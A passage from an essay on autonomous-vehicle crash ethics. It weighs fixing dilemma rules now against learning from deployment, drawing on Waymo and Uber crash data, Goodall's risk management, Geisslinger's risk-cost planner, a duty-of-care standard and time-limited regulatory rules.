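Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, so the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a delivery-vehicle company, but said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

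The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin restates the argument with newer evidence in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). He describes a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, when many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions because they were sending requests for confirmation faster than the remote staff could answer. The stranded cars made the news, although no Waymo car crashed and nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and those deaths did not make the news. Slotkin blames our habit of comparing machines with the excellent drivers we imagine ourselves to be.

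This is a good answer to people who want machines to be flawless. Someone who objects to sacrifice can accept all of Slotkin's figures, because that objection concerns how a company distributes the remaining harm. Waymo's numbers allow a rough estimate of whether the objection justifies a delay. Over 271 million miles, its cars had three serious crashes, 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. Suppose a one-year pause produced a perfect rule for harm scenarios that would have prevented all three, which is very unlikely. If the fleet's mileage stayed constant, the rule would take about 18 years to prevent as many serious crashes as the pause had added. A growing fleet would make up the loss sooner, but a company can also work on a rule without pausing its cars.

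### The people hurt while machines learn

Opponents of learning through use can reply that if a company relies on crashes to reveal its mistakes, people are hurt before it can fix them. Uber corrected its software, which may have made later pedestrians safer, only after one of its cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe. Doctors ordinarily have to ask people before enrolling them in a drug trial, but nobody asked the pedestrians of Tempe. On this view, a company that deploys its cars also chooses a group to bear the harm, and selects it by time and place instead of by age or helmet use.

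The risk falls unevenly. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89 per cent of Waymo's driverless miles. If the cars had turned out to be dangerous, people there would have suffered most of the harm that everyone else learned from.

A defender can point out that the company does not need anyone to be hurt. Uber's plans would have gone better if its car had stopped, and its engineers could have found the fault another way. In this respect the woman in Tempe differs from the motorcyclist in Keeling's example, whose body the car uses to stop a skid. But the defence is weaker if a company knows that its tests miss certain faults and relies on public roads to find them.

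A better defence compares early exposure with what people would have faced otherwise. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 71 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 90 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Residents of those cities were better off, on average, for having the cars early, and the people who lost out, if anyone did, were in cities that had to wait. Waymo (2026) estimated in a September post that it had prevented 841 injury crashes.

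But nobody knew this at the start. The ex ante argument requires a measure to lower people's risk at the time someone decides on it, and most of the evidence about a new machine comes from exposing people to it. By the time Uber's car was driving through Tempe in 2018, Kalra and Paddock had already shown that no practical amount of test-driving could establish a death rate. Uber could hope that its car would make pedestrians safer, but it could not have shown them that it did.

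Companies can reduce this problem but not solve it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and by the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, about 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. A company can drive those miles with an operator ready to take over. This protects people only if the operator is watching the road, which the operator in Tempe was not doing. An attentive operator will prevent some crashes, so engineers must work out afterwards what the car would have done alone.

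The charge of sacrifice is hardest to answer when a car starts worse than human drivers. Suppose a new model is 10 per cent more dangerous for five years and 50 per cent safer after that. A 20-year-old will probably gain from its early release. Someone aged 90 will probably face only the extra danger, and has much the same complaint as the residents who never ride under Program A. A count of total deaths over several decades would hide that complaint. RAND's comparison avoids this problem by starting with cars already safer than the average human driver.

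Waiting for better machines also puts people at risk without their consent. The 115 people killed on the roads on an average day did not vote to keep human drivers. A defender of delay could argue that a regulator who delays a car only allows these deaths, while a company that releases one causes the deaths that follow. But a government that licenses human drivers and builds their roads does more than allow these deaths, and the distinction seems too weak to justify a delay that leads to many more of them. It has more force when the difference in deaths is small or unknown, as it was in 2018. Compensating early victims of the machines without making them prove a defect would address part of their complaint, but they still would not have consented to the risk.

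### Learning without waiting for deaths

Near misses could provide much faster feedback. If a fleet met one deadly dilemma per billion miles but had a near miss of the same kind every million, Waymo would already have about 270 to study. Engineers could check which path the planner chose in each one and whom that path put at risk.

Near-miss counts can mislead, however. A car that braked sharply at every shadow would have few near misses with pedestrians and many with the vehicles behind it. Definitions also vary. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, close to a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the incidents come from several places and include near misses and software anomalies, while the mileage is only from California, so the study advises caution about the comparison.

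A company could simulate 60 dilemmas in an afternoon, or 60,000, and compare two rules under identical conditions. Waymo has also used simulation to replay real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track, without putting anyone on a public road at risk. They found that it had only six of the 14 driving skills they were looking for, and discovered dangerous situations that nobody had known it would handle badly.

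A simulator's reliability depends on how accurately it models the way people move and how badly a collision would injure them. An immature system gets these estimates wrong, and if a company used the same faulty injury model in its planner and its simulator, its rule would succeed in simulation every time. Checking the simulator still requires real crashes, although far fewer than 60 billion miles of driving would produce.

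Ordinary cars also provide evidence. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* points out that automatic systems already brake or steer when a driver fails to act. These systems can face the same dilemmas and sometimes react to objects that are not there, yet they save lives. Records of what they did just before a collision could help researchers estimate how often harm scenarios occur, although many of these systems can only brake and so have little choice about whom to endanger.

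Pooling data would help every method. American companies have to report crashes, but Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could start their analysis, and companies had blacked out some written accounts entirely. Teoh and colleagues want one clearly marked record per crash, standard injury categories, and compulsory mileage figures for each month and place. Without mileage figures, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. But a rising share of cyclist crashes could mean either more danger to cyclists or fewer crashes of other kinds.

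Even if companies pooled all their data, feedback on harm scenarios would arrive slowly. If dilemmas occur once per billion miles, five companies each driving 200 million miles a year would together encounter about one a year. The companies would also be running different planners, so each case would be evidence about only one planner.

This makes the independent agency in the German commission's Rule 8 more useful than it may appear. Investigators can learn from a single crash without a rate. One collision in Tempe showed that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and one in San Francisco showed how Cruise's taxi could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact. If the agency had access to the planner's scores for the paths it rejected, it could establish from one case whom the planner was set to endanger and by what weighting. It could then publish the finding for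 every manufacturer. A company has little reason to do this, and a confidential settlement prevents it. The agency could not learn from one crash whether a different weighting would have hurt fewer people over the next billion miles.

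## Is there a workable position between fixing choices now and waiting for feedback?

Because experience with dilemmas may come too slowly to correct a bad rule, several researchers and advisers have proposed that makers or governments fix part of a car's behaviour now, leave the rest open, and decide who may revise it. Each proposal still faces both original objections, that it directs harm to particular people and that it relies on knowledge nobody has yet.

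### Fair rules for everyday risk

Fourteen experts who advised the European Commission wanted to deal with dilemmas indirectly. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes twenty recommendations, and the fifth and sixth concern how cars spread danger among road users.

Under Recommendation 5, researchers would use crash statistics to compare the harm that each category of road user suffers with the time it spends on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 4 per cent of the hours but 12 per cent of the deaths, three times their share of the hours. Policymakers could then require carmakers to show that their cars reduce this ratio, for instance by slowing down near cyclists and giving them more room, even if that leaves drivers with less. The group would allow this only if cars can detect cyclists reliably and no other category suffers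 more total harm than it does now.

Recommendation 6 treats a dilemma as an extreme case of the same task, because it is hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management turns into a choice between victims. Policymakers may therefore let a car's behaviour in a dilemma "organically emerge" from the rules for everyday risk. The group considers the result acceptable by default if:

- the car complied with the main ethical and legal principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash;
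- it followed the principles for distributing risk; and
- no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

This approach works well even while the technology is immature. If a car mistakes a signpost for a cyclist and slows down, its passengers lose only a few seconds. Evidence also arrives much sooner, since ordinary collisions with cyclists are far more common than dilemmas. Under the group's first recommendation, no category of road user may face more danger than it does from conventional driving. That would rule out Program A, which saved lives in the imaginary town but put pedestrians at greater risk. The requirement applies to every new model and software update, so a company could not use its average safety record to hide a bad release.

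The answer to the objection about directing harm is weaker. If a planner keeps its distance from cyclists by penalising paths that come near them, the same penalty applies in an emergency and may send the car towards another vehicle. The group argues that extra care for cyclists corrects an existing inequality and does not value their safety more highly. That is a fair defence of the policy, but a penalty that somebody set beforehand still puts the people in the other vehicle at greater risk.

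The three conditions also apply to what the car did before the crash, not to whom it hit. Two cars with equally good records might both meet them even if, in the same emergency, one hit one person and the other hit five. The conditions regulate speed best. At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 8 metres from 40 km/h. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, the slower car can stop in time and faces no dilemma. A court can decide whether 50 km/h was reasonable on that street without comparing the worth of any victims.

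### From trolley problems to risk management

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, had already made a similar case for engineers. Critics can easily dismiss trolley problems as unrealistic, so Goodall prefers examples with uncertain outcomes. In one, the question is whether a car should change lanes given an estimated 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that the car's blind spot is clear.

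The answer depends on how bad each outcome would be. If the first two figures are independent, the chance that she is there and runs out is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while the chance that a vehicle is in the blind spot is 0.02. If either event would cause a collision, changing lanes is better unless hitting the vehicle would be more than about 31 times as bad as hitting her.

Risk management, like a cost function, multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability. Goodall gives an example from a Google patent, in which a car waits behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would give the car a better view but expose it to other dangers. In the patent, hitting a pedestrian has a size of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so its penalty is 1. The four kinds of collision listed have a combined penalty of 6.5, and interfering with a planned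 right turn has a penalty of 50.

Goodall stresses that these figures are only examples, but a planner that used them could accept considerable danger to avoid missing a turn, and an inspector should look for trade-offs like this.

Investigators can trace the method's calculation after a crash, and engineers can adjust it. The method also takes account of probability, which a strict order of priorities may not. Goodall describes a proposed system that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. A car following this order might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would result in only a mild collision.

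But acting on the sum of risks can shift risk onto people who gain nothing. In another patent, a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer. If poorer people own most of the small cars, they would bear most of the extra risk, even though no engineer meant to single them out.

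Goodall also warns against using the usual monetary values for preventing a death when death is fairly certain. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.4 million to prevent one expected death, but nobody may pay that sum and then kill someone. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Squaring each probability would be one way to do this. Suppose one path gives each of five people a 0.1 chance of dying, and another gives one person a 0.45 chance. Adding the probabilities gives 0.5 expected deaths on the first path and 0.45 on the second, so the car would endanger the one person. If the probabilities are squared first, the totals are 0.05 and about 0.2, so the car would take the path towards the five. This spreads the risk over more people but raises the expected number of deaths from 0.45 to 0.5.

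### A planner with fairness in its formula

Geisslinger and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, turned several such principles into working code. Their planner uses a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if nothing better is available, so it might stay behind some cyclists when overtaking them would be too dangerous. It then compares the remaining paths partly by a risk cost, which in simplified notation is:

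*risk cost = w₁A + w₂D + w₃Hᵞ − w₁C*

*A* is the average risk to everyone involved. *D* is the average difference between any two people's risks, so it penalises a path that puts most of the danger on one person. *H* is the worst injury that any collision on the path could cause, however unlikely, and the exponent *γ* (at least one) reduces its influence. *C* is a discount on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger because they broke a traffic rule, brought a heavy vehicle onto the road or had better ways to avoid the collision, though the designers never let it remove a person's risk entirely. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

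The earlier example of the pedestrian, the occupant and the cyclist shows how the principles can conflict. Suppose that braking has a 0.6 chance of hitting the pedestrian, with an injury of 0.3 on a scale from zero to one. Swerving has a 0.1 chance of giving the occupant an injury of 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of giving the cyclist one of 0.3. The three people's risks are then 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03, as before:

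| Principle | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.06 | 0.04 | Swerve |
| Average difference | 0.12 | 0.06 | Swerve |
| Worst injury, with *γ* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Brake |
| All three, weighted equally | 0.48 | 1.00 | Brake |

With *γ* at 30, the 0.90 shrinks to about 0.04 and the total favours swerving. So an exponent that few people outside the project would ever notice determines whether the pedestrian or the occupant bears the risk. If the discount for stepping out removed more than a third of the pedestrian's risk, even the first principle would favour braking.

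The weights thus bring back the objection about directing harm, and the equality term can make the planner raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one path gives three people risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, and another gives all three a risk of 0.10. With equal weights and the same worst injury on both paths, the average risk and the equality term add up to 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 for the first path and 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 for the second. The planner would take the second path because its total is lower. A smaller weight on equality would prevent this, but whoever sets the weights would have to know about the problem.

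The simulations support the planner's general aim. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the planner kept the car's own risk close to that of a selfish planner and lowered the risk to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated accidents were less conclusive because there were few of them and the injuries to people outside the car were similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues did not test responsibility, the part of the formula most likely to count against a particular person, because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car.

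They used equal weights only as an example, and wanted road users to agree on the actual weights and the maximum acceptable risk. They also suggested that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. Bicycle Network's *The bike friendly algorithm arrives politely* (2023) points out that a company could use the same freedom to sell "the most ethically selfish car".

The planner has also drawn academic criticism, including a response in the same journal, Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) report the criticism that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other. The worked example above shows such a conflict, with two principles favouring one manoeuvre and the third favouring the other.

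Tests of their own planner also suggest that a car can give too little weight to its own safety. The planner averages risk estimates from the perspectives of the car and the other road users, but they also tried counting only the other road users' perspectives. Compared with averaging, this setting put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer, and it had the worst overall results.

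The study is also evidence of how mature the approach is, since even a fair formula cannot distribute risk fairly if the forecasts behind it are wrong. The researchers forecast traffic with WaleNet, a neural network that Geisslinger had helped to develop. It often predicted physically impossible movements, sometimes with too much confidence, so they replaced those forecasts with ones from a simpler model.

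### Rules first, learning later

The decision can also be divided by time. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) proposed three phases, each to begin when the technology is ready.

In the first phase, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists publish rules that most people accept: injury is better than death, damage to property is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. When the rules conflict or do not cover a case, the car should "brake and evade". In the second phase, a neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions without the time pressure of a real emergency, and the original rules still limit what the car may do. In the third phase, the system must explain its decisions in ordinary language so that engineers can find out why it went wrong.

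Goodall compares this approach to raising a child, with parents enforcing limits while the child learns to reason. Starting with rules makes sense because the early rules require less of the sensors than choosing between two groups of people does. The rules also make it harder for a company to hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where only long-term crash trends might reveal it.

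A car may still have to select whom to harm when two options would cause similar injuries. Goodall wanted a separate measure of safety for these cases and suggested starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and in choosing who receives an organ transplant. Such estimates can depend on age or life expectancy, so a car that used them would select people by personal characteristics that German and European rules now exclude. "Brake and evade" has another problem, because the car may swerve toward someone who was in no danger.

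The learning phase depends on the people who do the scoring. Goodall wanted the network to learn how people think they should behave, rather than how they actually behave, because drivers often act to save themselves. But answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas changed with the wording of the question, so a network could learn preferences that reflect how the questionnaire was written. It could also learn something nobody intended if its examples covered too narrow a range of situations.

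Technology has not developed in Goodall's order either. Language models can already produce fluent explanations of a manoeuvre, but researchers are still working out how to test whether the stated reasons affected the manoeuvre. A regulator that took a fluent explanation as proof that a system had reached the third phase could approve one that had never properly completed the second.

### The same care for everyone

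A legal standard could avoid some of these problems by requiring less of the machine. Widen and Koopman's proposal would give the "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver owes that duty to every road user, supporters can argue that very few dilemmas remain.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. The car must do what it reasonably can to avoid them, and it may cross a solid line if the other lane is empty. But it must not mount the pavement and hit somebody else, because that person is owed care too. If there is no clear space, it brakes. Under these rules, the programmer never has to compare the pedestrian with the bystander.

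The duty also covers careless people. Goodall insists that a car should protect those at fault as well as its own occupants, and that escaping liability is not the same as behaving ethically. Casey's company, which saves money by driving into careless teenagers where the law bars their claims, would fail this standard.

Bonnefon and colleagues' fourth recommendation fits this approach. It allows cars to break a traffic rule for safety, but not for comfort or efficiency, provided that they can explain why and the courts can judge the decision afterwards. A car might mount a kerb to let an ambulance through, for example.

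The standard meets the objection about selective sacrifice better than a risk formula does, because it doesn't steer danger towards bystanders. But it settles most dilemmas in advance. If five people are in the lane and one is beside it, the car brakes and may kill the five. In Nyholm and Smids's example of the oncoming truck, the car with five occupants stays on the road. Someone who thinks the car should save the larger number will think these results are wrong, and a general duty of care does not show that they are right.

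Some cases also remain unresolved. Kohler's motorist had people ahead and on both sides and owed care to all of them. A car whose brakes have failed is in the same position.

Applying the word "reasonable" requires a further choice. In the worked example, swerving gave the cyclist a 0.03 chance of dying. A court would probably not expect a careful driver to impose that risk on a bystander. If the chance were 0.00003, it might well expect the driver to swerve to save the pedestrian. The limit lies somewhere between these figures, and an engineer who has to program it is in effect deciding how to weigh the cyclist's risk against the pedestrian's. Goodall makes the related point that traffic law would need definitions of words such as "obstruction" and "safe" that a computer could apply using uncertain data about what is in front of it.

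The duty requires less information than a rule for counting victims, because the car mainly has to detect whether its escape path is clear. That is still difficult for a detector that misses many children. Courts would also have to decide how good the careful driver in the comparison is. If the standard is human reaction time, a car may avoid blame for a death it could have prevented by reacting faster.

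Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reaches a simpler rule, that cars should brake by default rather than take evasive action. The article discusses a 2025 book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save. Hölzer replies that philosophers have never agreed on why one may turn a trolley but not push a man off a bridge. One response is to deny that one may turn the trolley, as Hölzer notes Thomson eventually did.

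That argument is weaker than it seems, because Thomson changed her mind only about the bystander, who can leave the trolley alone. She still thought the driver was permitted to turn it, and a moving car is more like the driver. The better reasons for braking are practical, such as Davnall's point that a car seldom has enough information to justify a swerve.

### Rules with a review date

These proposals leave different people in charge of revision, and none of them sets a date:

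| Proposal | Fixed now | Left open | Who revises it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair everyday risk | No category worse off than with conventional driving | Whom a car hits in a dilemma | Policymakers and makers, after reviewing recorded cases |
| The planner's formula | The principles | The weights and the maximum risk | Society as a whole, at no set time |
| Goodall's phases | Widely accepted priorities | Cases the priorities do not cover | Developers and other experts, as technology improves |
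| Duty of care | Reasonable care for everyone | What counts as reasonable | Courts, usually after someone is hurt |

Under a provisional rule, either the rule or the permission to drive under it would lapse on a set date unless somebody renewed it. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Owners would also be warned from the start that the settings may change, so they could not later complain that an update had removed permanent protection they had paid for.

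American regulators already put time limits on some permissions. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) describes two-year exemptions from federal vehicle standards and reports that Amazon's Zoox has obtained approval. Federal investigators were examining Tesla, which Bode accuses of refusing to take part in the process, and a time limit on exemptions has little effect on a company that never applies for one.

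Federal, state and local governments are writing other rules "one debate at a time", according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis got in the way of first responders.

In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion piece published by Streetsblog USA on 2 November, Tsipursky (2026) proposes a more systematic approach based on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which NHTSA had announced in July it was working to speed up. The standards would cover situations in which ordinary driving rules break down, such as when an ambulance needs a junction cleared or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Makers would have to identify these situations, demonstrate what the car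 does in each, and show what happens when its confidence drops. Remote helpers would have defined powers that regulators could check in a log and that could be withdrawn quickly. The public would get a plain-language "safety contract".

None of Tsipursky's examples involves choosing a victim, so his rules largely avoid the first objection. Regulators could test the rules now because the situations they cover arise often. The safe default is the weak point because it works only if the car detects that it can't handle a situation, and Cruise's taxi did not. Tsipursky also sets no review date.

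A provisional rule for harm scenarios could extend his approach. For a fixed period, cars would brake in an emergency and leave their lane only if there was good evidence that the space they were entering was clear. They would ignore personal characteristics and give their occupants no priority. The rule would leave open whether a car may ever steer towards a smaller group. An independent agency would review the rule, with access to the planner's scores for rejected paths.

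A renewal date is hard to choose because dilemmas may be too rare to provide new evidence by then. If they occur once per billion miles, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would face an average of only 0.4 in two years. The agency would usually have no new cases when the rule came up for renewal, and might renew it out of habit. It would learn more from near misses, simulations and the number of times the software detected people who were not there.

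The agency could therefore make the review depend on evidence as well as on a date. For example, it could consider the rule to save five people only after a fleet had gone through 75,000 emergencies (the number calculated earlier) without a false report. It could also require fresh evidence for each new kind of road, since Hölzer warns against assuming that a car that drives well in one environment will do so in others.

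The agency would also have to specify what happens if it misses its deadline. If the restrictions lapsed, the planner's ordinary cost function would determine who is endangered. A safer rule would keep the restrictions in force and let any permission to swerve towards people expire.

Review dates address only the objection that a choice is premature. Wörner's objection to ordering a machine to swerve into a mother and child would apply to a two-year rule as much as to a permanent one, however good the agency's evidence became.
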